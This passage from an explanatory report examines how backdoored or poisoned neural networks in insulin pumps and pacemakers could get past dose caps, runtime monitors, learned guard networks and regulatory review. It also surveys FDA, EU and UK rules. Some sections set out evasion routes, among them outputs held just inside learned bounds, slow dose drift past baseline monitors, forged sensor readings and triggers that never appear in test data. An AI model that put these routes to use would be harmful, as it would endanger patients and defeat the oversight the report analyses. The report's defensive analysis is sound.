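If the patient is about to eat a meal that needs 3 units, the early insulin does no harm and may prevent high blood glucose. If no meal comes, Venugopalan and colleagues expect the body's constant glucose production to use up the extra insulin over the next three hours, while the pump withholds the basal dose. Three hours without basal insulin offsets the 3 extra units, but not quite in time, because withholding insulin also takes hours to have its full effect.

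Suppose, for simplicity, that each dose acts evenly over four hours. Three hours after the attack:

- Three quarters of the early insulin has acted, lowering glucose by 3 × ¾ × 50 = 112 mg/dL.
- The pump has withheld 3 units of basal insulin. Since it would have delivered them gradually, only three eighths of their effect would have appeared by now, so the saving is 3 × ⅜ × 50 = 56 mg/dL.
- The net fall is 112 − 56 = 56 mg/dL.

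The sleeping patient would reach 54 mg/dL, stay there for about an hour and take until the seventh hour to recover fully. This sum leaves out the body's own defences against low glucose, which might soften the fall. The same advance has very different results in different circumstances:

| Situation | Lowest glucose |
|---|---|
| A meal that needs 3 units follows | No low expected |
| No meal, target of 140 mg/dL | 84 mg/dL |
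| No meal, target of 110 mg/dL | 54 mg/dL |
| No meal, target of 140 mg/dL, exercise has doubled the effect of insulin | 28 mg/dL or less |

In the October 2024 version of their paper, Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong prediction could cause low glucose in the worst case. They claim only that the cap limits the damage, which is a fair description of its effect on this patient.

A smaller allowance would be much safer. Under the same assumptions, the fall depends on the square of the number of hours allowed:

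| Basal insulin allowed early | Units for this patient | Fall if no meal comes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 6 mg/dL |
| 2 hours | 2 | 25 mg/dL |
| 3 hours | 3 | 56 mg/dL |

But a network that can give only 1 unit before a meal has little room to improve on the reactive model.

The cap counts only excess insulin from the previous three hours, so a compromised network could deliver another 3 units of excess once the first is no longer counted. The patient with a target of 140 mg/dL could receive this second excess when glucose is at 84, which could bring it down to about 52 an hour later. GlucOS has another rule for this situation, which sets the pump rate to zero whenever current or predicted glucose is at or below a threshold. This shutoff is needed because the cap alone would allow a series of moderate overdoses, but it can't replace the cap because it would act too late after a large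 one.

### Tenfold overdosing in 21 virtual patients

Venugopalan and colleagues ran their network on 21 virtual patients without an attack, and it kept glucose in range 88.44% of the time on average. When they multiplied every dose by ten, time in range fell to 0%, and the patients had low glucose for the whole simulation. With the cap in place, the same attack left them in range 78.22% of the time. The 2024 and October 2025 versions of the paper give the same figures.

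This is a large effect, and 78.22% time in range is above the 70% that the American Diabetes Association recommends. But it is about four percentage points below the 82.48% that the reactive model achieved alone, so under attack the patients were somewhat worse off than if they had never had the network. Time in range does not distinguish low glucose from high, so the result does not show how much of the remaining 22% was low glucose, which is far more urgent.

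The attack was also extreme and constant. The researchers chose it because it would do the most harm, and they acknowledge that subtler attacks are possible. A backdoor would probably leave most doses unchanged, so it would do less harm on average. But its trigger could come at a bad moment, such as the night after hard exercise, when even 3 units of insulin delivered early are dangerous. A patient whose blood sugar was dangerously low for two hours could still be in the target range for more than 90% of that day.

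### Comparing glucose with the insulin given

Both the cap and the reactive model rely on an estimate of how strongly insulin affects the user. That estimate can suddenly become wrong, for example during exercise or if the pump's tube enters a vein. GlucOS therefore compares the change in glucose over each half hour with the change it calculates from the recorded doses. It stops insulin delivery if

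expected change − actual change > 30 mg/dL.

If the doses should have lowered glucose by 20 mg/dL but it fell by 55, the difference between the expected and actual change is −20 − (−55) = 35 mg/dL, and the pump stops delivering insulin. Delivery resumes if the difference returns to normal within two hours. Otherwise, GlucOS alerts the user and switches to manual dosing.

This check, which Venugopalan and colleagues call the biological invariant, protects a patient whose body has become more sensitive to insulin than the cap allows for. It does not catch an overdose that the pump records. If a backdoor commands too much insulin, GlucOS predicts a steep fall in glucose from the recorded dose, and the measured fall matches the prediction, so the check does not intervene.

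Sensor error limits the check's precision. GlucOS allows for errors of 10% in each reading, so two readings near 150 mg/dL could differ by 30 mg/dL with no real change in glucose. In 90 days of one user's data, the check failed about 1,600 times, which the researchers put at 9.0% of the time. The longest run of failures lasted 65 minutes, too short to trigger manual dosing. The researchers examined one week closely and attributed all five episodes to exercise. They did not test the check in simulation because existing simulators don't support such changes in the body.

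GlucOS also switches from the network to the reactive model when readings are missing, and switches back only when the network has all the readings it needs. This feature is meant for ordinary sensor dropouts, but it could also stop a trigger made of missing readings from reaching the network.

### Which code the proofs cover

Venugopalan and colleagues used machine-checked proofs on the parts of GlucOS that calculate, limit and deliver doses. They proved 31 properties of eight functions, such as that a basal rate is never negative and never exceeds the user's maximum. In the process they found nine bugs, seven of which would have allowed invalid commands, such as a negative dose or one lasting zero seconds. The bugs were in less prominent code that a reviewer might have thought harmless, such as the handling of user settings, and none was in the core dosing algorithms.

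The code that moderates doses is only 25 lines long, but the trusted part of the app has about 5,100 lines, and a fault elsewhere in that part could still bypass the cap. The proofs also apply, strictly, only to a copy of the code in Dafny, a language built for proofs. The researchers translated this copy by hand, line by line, from Swift, the language of the iPhone app, and ran matching tests on both versions.

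The proofs also hold only if the stored settings are correct. The allowance depends on the basal rate, so an attacker who changed that setting from 1 to 2 units an hour would raise the allowance from 3 units to 6 without changing the verified code. A manufacturer should prevent the learned controller from changing the settings that determine the cap, and should be wary of a network that adjusts the basal rate for the user.

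A command can still change after it has passed the cap. GlucOS reaches the pump through a driver, a program of about 14,500 lines that turns a dose into radio messages. GlucOS compares those messages with the doses it approved. The researchers tested this check by attaching a pump to a stuffed animal and altering the driver so that it added, dropped and changed commands. The check caught every manipulation, and it raised no false alarms in a week of normal use by one person. If the driver drops a command to stop delivery, GlucOS itself sends the stop command to the pump.

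### Seven people, one of them on the pump

Seven people with type 1 diabetes have used some part of GlucOS in daily life, but it controlled insulin for only one of them. The other six, all students, used its low-glucose alerts for two months alongside the alarms on their own monitors. The alert fits a straight line to the last 20 minutes of readings and warns the user if that line crosses the low threshold within the next 15 minutes. All six spent less time with low glucose, and their average fell from 2.7% to 1.6% of the time.

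The alerts originally ran in a separate app that received its data over the internet. One participant went canoeing, lost the connection and got no alerts. The researchers then moved the alerts into the trusted part of the system, which made that part more complicated but let the alerts work offline. A medical manufacturer would face the same choice about any protection that depends on a server.

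The seventh user, whom the paper calls Bob, began using the full system in November 2023. The reactive model dosed his insulin until late January 2024, when the neural network took over. Over one week with the network, his time in range was 97.2%, compared with 96.3% before, and he had no low readings. He later replaced the network with rules similar to those of OpenAPS.

During that week, the two controllers agreed 33.0% of the time, the pump followed the network 39.9% of the time, and GlucOS used the reactive model's command for the remaining 27.1%. The cap intervened often, even though nobody was attacking the system. An intervention is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, since an investigator would have to find one malicious command among many ordinary disagreements. The week's data are also weak evidence of safety under attack, because they come from one person with excellent control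 using a network that was working as intended.

### Monitors that predict harm

A cap limits insulin without predicting what it will do. A runtime monitor forecasts the patient's glucose and intervenes if it expects a hazard. Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023), in *KnowSafe*, built one that both predicts hazards and corrects the controller's commands:

1. A neural network forecasts glucose over a short and a long period.
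2. If either forecast goes below 70 or above 180 mg/dL, the monitor calculates how long remains.
3. A search algorithm plans a route back to the target range, with limits on how fast glucose may change.
4. A second network converts the route into insulin doses.

The researchers added medical knowledge to the training of both networks. They penalised the first for forecasts that jumped by unrealistic amounts, and the second for doses that broke clinical rules, such as the rule to stop insulin when glucose is very low.

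The monitor was tested on two insulin controllers with simulated patients, using faults that stopped delivery, changed doses, altered the controller's inputs or froze its internal values. The faults were temporary and could depend on a triggering condition, so they resembled a backdoor more closely than constant overdosing would. Each run covered 12.5 hours without meals or exercise, like a night after dinner. Leaving out meals probably made glucose easier to forecast, because meals are a major source of uncertainty.

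| Type of monitor | Hazards successfully mitigated |
|---|---|
| Rules only | 50.9% |
| Learned from data only | 52.7% |
| *KnowSafe*, which combines both | 92.8% |

Zhou and colleagues report a low false-alarm rate and no missed hazards, so the 92.8% suggests that some patients were harmed in simulation even though the monitor had predicted it. Some warnings may have left too little time to act.

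Even a hypothetical false-alarm rate of 1% per decision would produce about three false alarms a day in a device that makes 288 decisions daily. Users might never notice if the monitor only trimmed a dose each time, but many would turn off an alarm that sounded at night.

*KnowSafe* can raise a dose to prevent high glucose, so a faulty or compromised monitor could itself cause an overdose. A component that can only reduce insulin can't do that, though it could still leave the patient with too little. If a manufacturer uses a monitor like *KnowSafe*, it would be sensible to place a simple cap on the dose after it. Zhou and colleagues propose putting the monitor in the pump, close to the mechanism that delivers insulin, and assume that an attacker cannot tamper with it. GlucOS runs on a phone, so its safety also depends on the phone's operating system.

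A simpler kind of monitor compares each dose with the user's own history. If someone's automatic doses at night have stayed below 1 unit for three months, the monitor could block a 3-unit dose at 3 am until the user confirms it. This would catch a sudden overdose and could be written in a few lines of code. It works badly when insulin needs change for good reasons, such as an infection or a growth spurt. An attacker could also evade it by raising doses slowly. If the monitor keeps updating its baseline, an increase of 2% a week would double the doses in 35 weeks without producing one unusual dose.

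### When the guard is also a neural network

A limit learned from data can follow the patient's needs more closely than a fixed one. *ReLUSyn* (Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues, 2021) studies an insulin system in which one network chooses the dose and two others learn its safe upper and lower bounds. A dose outside the bounds raises an alarm, but a dose just below the upper bound does not, even if the controller repeats it all night.

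The researchers assumed an attacker who knows the network's weights and can slightly alter its inputs, which are 37 glucose values and 37 insulin values. Their tool searched for small changes that would move the output as far as possible without raising an alarm. It succeeded in all 205 tests in which it could change every input, but in fewer than 1% of those in which it could change only two. Each attack took the tool less than a second.

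Kashyap and colleagues appear to have swapped the labels for dose and glucose in these figures. They call the network's output a dose, yet they give typical values of 100 to 300 and measure the overdoses in mg/dL, a unit of glucose concentration. They also place glucose readings between 0 and 0.3. The network probably forecast glucose, as it does in Dutta and colleagues' own account of the system. If so, the attacks shifted a forecast by 10 or 20 mg/dL. For a patient with a correction factor of 50, that changes a dose by 0.2 to 0.4 units, which matters only if it happens repeatedly.

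The argument about limits still holds, and a backdoor would make the attack easier. These attackers had to search for weaknesses in a network that nobody had tampered with, whereas someone who plants a backdoor can train the network to keep its output just inside the bounds whenever the trigger appears.

Kashyap and colleagues attacked only the controller, but the guard networks can also be compromised. If a manufacturer trains the controller and the guard on the same poisoned data, both may learn the same trigger, and the guard could raise its upper bound when the controller raises the dose. Even a guard trained on clean data may give a meaningless bound for inputs unlike any it has seen. The same concerns apply to the networks in *KnowSafe* and to the learned safety layer in the exercise trial. A learned guard can improve treatment, but only a limit that doesn't depend on learned weights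 is independent of the threat.

### Backup protections in pacemakers

Conventional pacemakers have several protections against faulty timing. Engineers designed these protections to handle component failures and software errors, and nobody appears to have tested them against a backdoored model. Any judgment of how well they would work against one is therefore an inference from what each protection does.

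An upper rate limit sets the fastest rate at which the device will pace in response to activity in the heart's upper chambers or a motion sensor. With a limit of 120 beats a minute, pulses must be at least half a second apart. If a compromised controller commanded 200 beats a minute, the device would still pace at only 120.

That limit may run in the same software as the controller, so pacemakers also have runaway protection. This is a separate safeguard, typically a circuit, that blocks pulses that come too close together, even if the main software or timer has failed. Its ceiling must be higher than any rate a clinician might program. If the ceiling is 180 beats a minute, an attacker who got past the software limit could pace the heart at 180, which a healthy person might tolerate for a while but a patient with heart failure might not. A device that ends fast rhythms by briefly pacing even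 faster also needs an exception to the ceiling. If a learned model decides when that exception applies, the model can bypass the ceiling.

When a pacemaker's main system fails, the device switches to backup pacing, a basic mode with fixed settings in which simple circuits or a small program pace the heart whenever they sense no beat. Common triggers for the switch include a watchdog timer and a memory check that detects corrupted data. The main software has to reset the timer at regular intervals, so if the software crashes, the timer runs out and the backup starts.

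Neither cue would reveal a backdoor. A backdoored model runs on time and resets the watchdog as usual, and it passes the memory check because its weights are exactly the ones the manufacturer installed. The device therefore gets no signal to switch to its backup, even though the backup is ready.

Limits on fast pacing also don't help when a compromised classifier registers beats that didn't happen, which stops the device from pacing. To prevent this, the device would need a second beat detector that doesn't use the learned model, such as a voltage threshold. If that detector found no beat for two seconds, the device could deliver a pulse regardless of the model's output.

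Designers would mostly use a learned classifier because simple thresholds confuse noise with heartbeats, and this safeguard relies on a simple threshold. In a noisy signal, the threshold detector might count the noise as beats and fail to intervene. If engineers made it less sensitive, it would miss weak but genuine beats and deliver pulses on top of them, and a badly timed pulse can start a dangerous rhythm. The device could instead pace at a fixed rate regardless of what it senses, but that carries the same risk whenever the heart is beating by itself.

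An independent limit is harder to design for a defibrillator, because an unnecessary shock and a missed one can both kill. A cap on shocks per episode would limit how often a compromised model could shock a healthy heart, but it would not prevent the first unnecessary shock. For a model that withholds shocks, engineers could add a rule that charges the device for a shock whenever the heart rate stays extremely high for several seconds, regardless of the classifier's output. The rule would have to ignore heart rates that people reach during exercise, so it would miss slower rhythms that can also be lethal. It would also bring back some of the unnecessary shocks that the classifier was meant to prevent.

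### What still gets past the limits

False sensor data can defeat a limit that depends on the same sensor. Suppose the patient's glucose is 110 mg/dL but forged readings show 260. The reactive model alone calculates a dose of (260 − 110) ÷ 50 = 3 units, and a compromised network can add its 3-unit advance. The patient receives 6 extra units, enough to lower glucose by 300 mg/dL. The biological check would not help, because GlucOS takes no action when glucose appears higher than expected, since a meal would look the same. Venugopalan and colleagues assume that the sensor and pump hardware are free from attack, while Zhou and colleagues rely on another system to catch forged readings first.

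A ceiling on total automatic insulin that no glucose reading can raise would reduce this danger. So would a second sensor, or a fingerstick test before any unusually large correction. These measures also help against natural sensor faults.

Underdosing is less urgent, and GlucOS limits it too. When the researchers cut the network's doses to a tenth, the virtual patients still spent more than 70% of the time in range with the cap in place. But most of the protections in these systems work by withholding insulin, so an attacker might harm the patient by triggering them. A forged steep fall in glucose would make GlucOS stop delivery for up to two hours. After two hours, a patient who needs 1 unit an hour would be 2 units short, enough to raise glucose by 100 mg/dL. GlucOS would then switch to manual dosing until the user intervened, which is a problem for a small child or someone who is asleep.

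Harm can also accumulate within the limits. The GlucOS account covers only three hours, so it can't be used to detect a pattern that lasts for months. If the lower limit on insulin allowed it, a compromised network could hold glucose near 175 mg/dL instead of 130 without changing time in range. The user would see nothing that looked like an attack from day to day, but years of higher glucose increase the risk of damage to blood vessels.

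The obvious response is to tighten the limits, but tight limits cost patients some of the benefit of a good controller. Venugopalan and colleagues measured this cost by running their normal network with and without the cap. The table gives the average time in range with the reactive model alone, and the percentage points that the network added to it:

| Age group | Reactive model alone | Added by the network without the cap | Added by the network with the cap |
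|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88.25% | 5.24 | 4.63 |
| Adolescents | 81.98% | 3.25 | 0.40 |
| Children | 77.31% | 9.29 | 8.11 |

Adults and children kept most of the network's improvement, but adolescents lost nearly all of it. For adolescents, a manufacturer would have to find a better limit or show that the network was still worth the added risk of a backdoor.

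## What do regulators require, and does it cover backdoors?

Device makers in the US and the EU must protect their products from tampering and limit the harm a faulty product could do. Both duties cover some backdoors, though none of the main rules appears to require a test for hidden triggers. The FDA mentions backdoors in a draft on AI-enabled devices, but it has no legal force. An EU law that mentions data poisoning is due to apply to medical devices from August 2028.

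### What is binding in the United States

An American manufacturer must obey statutes, regulations and the conditions of its device's authorisation. FDA guidance, which contains most of the detailed advice on security, describes how the agency thinks a manufacturer could comply, but a manufacturer may choose another way that satisfies the law.

Ignoring the guidance is still risky, because the FDA decides whether the product can be sold. Pacemakers and defibrillators need premarket approval, the most demanding route. Many insulin systems use the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks encryption against a newly discovered threat. If the manufacturer could not supply adequate data, the agency would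 probably refuse to find the software equivalent to the older product.

The main binding rule on security is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022. It covers any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly. Bluetooth counts, and so do a USB port and the magnetic link between an implant and the machine that programs it, so most modern pumps and pacemakers should qualify. The manufacturer must:

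- submit a plan for finding, fixing and disclosing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale
- maintain processes that give a reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure
- release patches on a regular cycle, and as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks
- provide a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones

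A backdoor discovered in a dosing network would probably count as a critical vulnerability, and the manufacturer would have to release a fix quickly. It is less clear what the law requires before a backdoor is discovered. The FDA counts update servers among the "related systems" that must be secure, but it is uncertain whether the computers used to train the model also count. Many of the attacks researchers have demonstrated take place on those computers.

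Section 524B also applies only when a manufacturer seeks permission to sell a device. Neural networks have apparently dosed insulin only in trials, for which the FDA recommends fewer documents. These documents include a bill of materials, diagrams of the system's security and a consent form that warns of cybersecurity risks. The agency says a threat model and security test results could be helpful, but it does not specifically recommend them. Requiring less documentation is reasonable for a small, supervised trial, but the manufacturer might later sell the same network, and a backdoor introduced before the trial could then reach many more people.

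### The February 2026 cybersecurity guidance

The FDA issued its current cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the agency issued the revision under a category meant for minor changes and clarifications. The revision aligns the guidance with a new, binding quality regulation, which took effect the day before and incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard for how device makers manage quality.

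#### The threat model

A threat model describes how someone could attack a system and what would stop them. The FDA recommends that threat models cover the supply chain, manufacturing and updates as well as the finished device. It also advises manufacturers to assume that an attacker controls the communications network and can alter, drop or replay messages. A manufacturer following this advice for a learned insulin controller would have to consider what the controller does when an attacker chooses which glucose readings go missing.

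The agency also recommends separately analyzing attacks that could harm many patients at once. This advice is mainly about connected devices that an attacker could compromise at the same time, but a corrupted model installed in every pump would be an obvious case to include.

How a manufacturer scores these threats affects whether it takes a backdoor seriously. Under ISO 14971, the main standard for safety risks, manufacturers combine the probability of harm with its severity. The FDA argues that manufacturers can't estimate the probability of a cyber incident from past data, so they should assess how easily someone could exploit the weakness.

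Suppose a backdoor's trigger is a specific sequence of 12 glucose readings that would occur by chance less than once in 900 years among 10,000 users. Safety assessors could reasonably dismiss an accident that rare, but an attacker who knows the sequence and can forge readings could produce it at any time. The FDA similarly notes that an ordinary software fault that rarely occurs in normal use may be acceptable until someone learns how to cause it repeatedly.

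#### The bill of materials

The FDA wants the bill of materials to include the standard identifying information for each software component. It also asks for each component's level of support and the date when support ends. If a supplier announces that one version of a library is corrupt, the manufacturer can use the bill of materials to find which devices contain it.

The bill of materials is less useful for a backdoor that enters during training. The corrupted rollout buffer in Vyas and colleagues' attack planted a backdoor but did not need to be in the finished product, so a bill of materials that covered only the device's software could omit it. It might also list a neural network as one component without recording who supplied the training data or which simulator produced that data. A manufacturer could keep a second list for the training process, with the version and source of every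 dataset, simulator, library and pretrained model.

#### Security testing

The FDA recommends several kinds of test, including:

- fuzz testing, which feeds malformed or unexpected inputs to the software
- penetration testing, in which skilled testers try to break in
- analysis of the code, including a search for passwords written into it
- scans for known vulnerabilities

These tests could find a weakness that lets an intruder replace the model file, but they are much less likely to find a backdoor inside the model. If an hour of readings can form a trillion plausible sequences, ten million random fuzz tests would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including one particular trigger. Even if one did, a tester watching only for crashes would miss it, because the software would run normally while commanding too much insulin. Code analysis can also miss the backdoor, because it is in the network's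 weights and the program that runs them may be faultless.

The FDA also recommends digital signatures and other checks that software and data have not changed. It acknowledges that these checks verify the integrity of data but not its validity. If a clinic's employee uploads false glucose records through a genuine account, the files will pass the checks.

#### Updates to the algorithm

The FDA's guidance has a weakness that matters particularly for learned controllers. It lets manufacturers submit less documentation for changes it considers unlikely to affect cybersecurity, such as a change to an algorithm that leaves the software's architecture, structure and connectivity as they were.

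This is sensible for a conventional program. If an engineer adjusts a dosing formula, the pump is no easier to break into. But a manufacturer could describe retraining a network as the same kind of change, and retraining is one of the main opportunities to plant a backdoor. The manufacturer would still have to provide a bill of materials and should report any critical vulnerabilities. The FDA also says it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, but an unknown one would be easier to miss under the shorter review.

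#### Advice that could limit the harm

The FDA recommends features that protect critical functions even after an attacker has compromised part of the device, such as isolating one process from another. It presents this resilience as a margin of safety against unknown vulnerabilities. This is some of the most useful advice for a pump maker because it does not depend on finding a backdoor. An independent cap on insulin is a good example of such a feature.

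### The draft on AI-enabled devices

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) deals with the threat more directly. The agency describes data poisoning as deliberately inserting inauthentic or maliciously altered data. In a passage on bias, it warns that attackers could embed backdoors during training and later use them to trigger biased behaviour. The same method could be used to cause a sudden insulin overdose, though most people would not call that bias.

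To counter poisoning, the FDA suggests that manufacturers check where their data came from, clean it, look for anomalies and use cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes. The manufacturer could use it to detect changes made to a dataset after recording the hash, but not data that was false from the start.

The agency also suggests adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately misleading inputs so that it learns to resist them. This can help against small forged changes to the readings, but not necessarily against a planted trigger.

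At a minimum, the FDA asks manufacturers for fuzz and penetration testing, and for an explanation of how the tests address the risks to the model. A manufacturer could meet this minimum without running any of the trigger searches that researchers have developed. But a manufacturer that took the request for an explanation seriously would struggle to justify relying on those two tests alone to address the risk of a backdoor in a network's weights.

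In the same draft, the FDA also asks manufacturers to test performance on independent data and, where appropriate, to hide the test data from the model's developers. That would make it harder for a dishonest developer to choose a trigger that the test omits, though a rare trigger might be absent anyway. The agency also encourages manufacturers to plan how they will monitor performance after release, including changes in the inputs and missing values. Monitoring could reveal a backdoor once it had started to affect patients.

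Every page of the draft carries the words "Not for Implementation". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is on the A-list, the FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The previous year it was on the B-list, the documents the agency would finish only if it had the resources. The move makes a final version more likely but does not guarantee one, since the FDA decided not to develop four documents from an earlier A-list, according to MedTech Dive.

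The draft already seems to be affecting reviews. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a dramatic increase in the agency's security questions about machine-learning devices, including questions on data poisoning. The law firm gives no figures and advises companies on these submissions, so its account is weak evidence of the increase's size. Still, it suggests that manufacturers should start preparing answers before the draft is final.

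### CR515 and what FDA recognition means

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) writes standards and guidance for medical technology. Its document CR515:2025 deals with security threats specific to machine-learning devices, from data collection through design and use to maintenance. AAMI (2026) announced in March 2026 that the FDA had added it to its database of recognised standards.

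FDA recognition means that manufacturers can use CR515 to support a submission, but they may use a different method instead. For a recognised standard, a manufacturer can file a declaration of conformity, a formal statement that it has met the standard, with supporting evidence if needed. This can save both sides from arguing over whether the method is acceptable. The FDA may still conclude that the device is unsafe.

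CR515 is also a consensus report, which is shorter and quicker to produce than a full standard. AAMI chose that form because the threats were developing rapidly, and it got advice to manufacturers sooner. But it is harder for a manufacturer to show that it followed practical guidance than that it met a numerical limit. A reviewer who sees CR515 cited in a submission would still need to ask what the manufacturer did about backdoors.

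### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

A manufacturer normally has to consider whether each significant change to a device needs a new submission. This would be slow for a model that developers expect to retrain often. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve certain future changes when it authorises the device. According to National Law Review, the agency issued its initial guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and the final version in August 2025.

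A plan has three main parts:

1. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, such as retraining the dosing network on more data.
2. It sets out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each new version.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.

The guidance is not binding, but Congress has given the FDA authority to approve such plans. Once the FDA authorises one, the manufacturer can make the agreed changes without a new submission only if it follows the plan.

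Suppose a plan allows a new network if patients' time in range falls by no more than 1 percentage point. A backdoor makes the network cause one extra two-hour episode of low blood glucose in 1,000 days of test data. This lowers time in range by 2 hours out of 24,000, or about 0.008 percentage points, so the network passes easily. If the trigger never occurs in the test data, the backdoor does not lower the measured time in range at all.

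An approved plan can therefore let a backdoored update reach patients without another FDA review. It can also improve security, because the manufacturer and the FDA must agree on the tests before anyone trains the new network. Those tests could include a search for triggers, a comparison with the previous version on unusual inputs, and a new check that the dose cap works.

In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA also asked how its expectations should apply when a device relies on another company's foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many uses. The paper sets no policy, according to National Law Review (2026). The tiny networks in insulin trials are not generative, but a pump maker that bought a pretrained forecasting model would face the same question of who must show that it is free of backdoors.

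### Rules for devices that close the loop

The FDA has separate, non-binding guidance from 2023 for devices that measure the body and adjust treatment automatically, a technology it calls physiologic closed-loop control. The guidance includes recommendations on how the controller should respond when a sensor fails, when the patient reacts unusually or when the system has to switch to a fallback mode. The agency's draft on AI names this guidance as relevant to devices that use the technology.

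This approach addresses backdoors indirectly, since engineers who plan for a controller that commands the wrong dose, whatever the cause, also plan for some of the harm a backdoor could do. As in pacemakers, though, a compromised network may show no sign that would trigger the device's switch to its fallback.

Some insulin systems must also meet special controls, which are binding conditions the FDA sets for a type of moderate-risk device. These controls apply to glucose monitors, pumps and dosing controllers designed to work with compatible products from other companies. A controller's manufacturer must provide evidence of clinical performance and of secure, reliable communication with the sensor and pump. It must also show that treatment stays safe when the connection fails, and the system must record critical events.

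The requirement on lost connections may protect against a backdoor triggered by missing readings. If the system switches to preset basal insulin when readings stop, a compromised network no longer controls the dose. But a short pattern of gaps might not cause the switch. The event record could help investigators afterwards if it includes the network's inputs as well as its commands.

In interoperable products, where one company makes the controller and another makes the pump, the pump maker can also build in a limit on insulin delivery that doesn't depend on the people who trained the network. The limit might have to be simple, such as a maximum amount per hour, because the pump may not have the patient's glucose level.

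### The European Union

Two sets of rules matter in the EU. The Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, places automated insulin systems and pacemakers in class III, the highest-risk group. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess these devices before they go on sale.

Under the regulation, manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art and include information security in their risk management. They must also protect the device against unauthorised access and reduce the risks from a single fault. If a manufacturer treats a wrong command from the neural network as a single fault, the duty to reduce those risks supports placing an independent limit on the network's commands. The regulation does not specify a test for poisoned data.

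The AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by an outside body. A neural network that doses insulin or decides whether to shock the heart would meet these conditions, and a learned safety layer that suspends insulin probably would too.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data (data poisoning) and on pretrained components (model poisoning). These duties cover several ways to plant a backdoor, including the poisoned world model that Riaño and colleagues tested.

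The duty applies "where appropriate", which leaves room for disagreement, and the Act leaves the choice of test to technical standards and the people who apply them. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits an outside hacker better than an employee with permission to edit the data, but the passage on poisoning isn't limited to unauthorised third parties.

It is also unclear whether the Act would cover a PID controller if an engineer had fitted its three constants to data. The Act applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and it excludes software that follows only rules written by people. Burbano and colleagues showed that a PID controller of this kind in a vehicle can have a backdoor, so a controller could have one even if the Act did not cover it. The device rules apply whether or not the Act does.

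The high-risk duties for products such as medical devices were due to apply from August 2027, but amendments that entered into force in July 2026 delayed them to 2 August 2028. This could change again, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would apply to them only through later device legislation. Until these duties apply, manufacturers must address data poisoning under the general device rules.

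### The United Kingdom

Great Britain's device law has no equivalent of Article 15. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives, impose general duties on safety and performance. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces them and has been developing guidance on software and AI, but guidance does not create a legal duty to test for backdoors. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. A company that sells the same pump in Britain and the EU may find it easiest to build one version that meets the EU requirements.

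### Four standards and where they help

International standards fill in much of the detail that laws leave out. They are generally voluntary, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow an accepted standard usually has to show that its own method works just as well.

- **ISO 14971** covers risk management. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates the probability and severity of harm, reduces the risks, and checks what remains. An overdose is a hazard whether or not anyone intended it.
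- **IEC 62304** covers the software life cycle. The manufacturer plans, documents and tests its software, with more work where a failure could do more harm. It also keeps track of versions and of components that other people wrote.
- **IEC 81001-5-1** covers security throughout the product's life. The manufacturer considers threats during design, tests its protections, and handles vulnerabilities after release. The FDA names it as one possible framework for secure development.
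- **IEC 60601-1-10** covers physiologic closed-loop controllers. The manufacturer specifies how the controller should behave across different patients and disturbances, and what happens when it can't work properly. It applies more naturally to an external pump than to a pacemaker, because implants have their own family of standards.

A manufacturer could apply all four carefully and still not look for a backdoor in a network. IEC 62304, for example, requires manufacturers to control software versions. If a manufacturer applies that control to the finished weights but not to the training data and simulator, it can record exactly which model it released without detecting that the model was compromised during training.

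### What the requirements would do about a backdoor

The last column of the table is a judgment based on the attacks and defences that researchers have tested, mostly outside medicine.

| Requirement | Binding? | Evidence from the manufacturer | Prevent, find or contain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Yes | Vulnerability plan, secure processes, patches, bill of materials | Prevents some tampering; speeds repair after discovery |
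| FDA cybersecurity guidance | No | Threat model, security diagrams, test reports | Prevents some tampering; its advice on resilience can contain harm |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | No | Data controls, fuzz and penetration tests | Prevents some poisoning; unlikely to find a trigger |
| AAMI CR515 | No | Analysis of machine-learning threats | Depends on the measures the manufacturer chooses |
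| Approved change plan | Yes, once authorised | Planned changes, test methods, risk assessment | Finds a backdoor only if the plan includes a suitable search |
| FDA closed-loop guidance and IEC 60601-1-10 | No | Response to faults and disturbances, fallback mode | Contains some harm |
| Special controls for interoperable insulin systems | Yes | Clinical data, secure communication, safe response to lost signals, event records | Contains some harm; helps an investigation |
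| EU Medical Device Regulation | Yes | State-of-the-art development, security, protection after a single fault | Prevents some tampering; contains some harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from August 2028 | Measures against data and model poisoning | Could do all three, but sets no specific test |
| ISO 14971 | No | Hazards, risk estimates, controls | Contains harm if the manufacturer considers a malicious controller |
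| IEC 62304 and IEC 81001-5-1 | No | Development records, security tests, vulnerability handling | Prevents some tampering |

### An assurance case for a hypothetical pump

A manufacturer could meet many of these requirements separately and still not show that the device as a whole is safe. An assurance case connects them by starting with a claim about safety, breaking it into smaller claims and giving evidence for each one. The FDA has recommended this approach for infusion pumps since 2014, though the recommendation is not binding.

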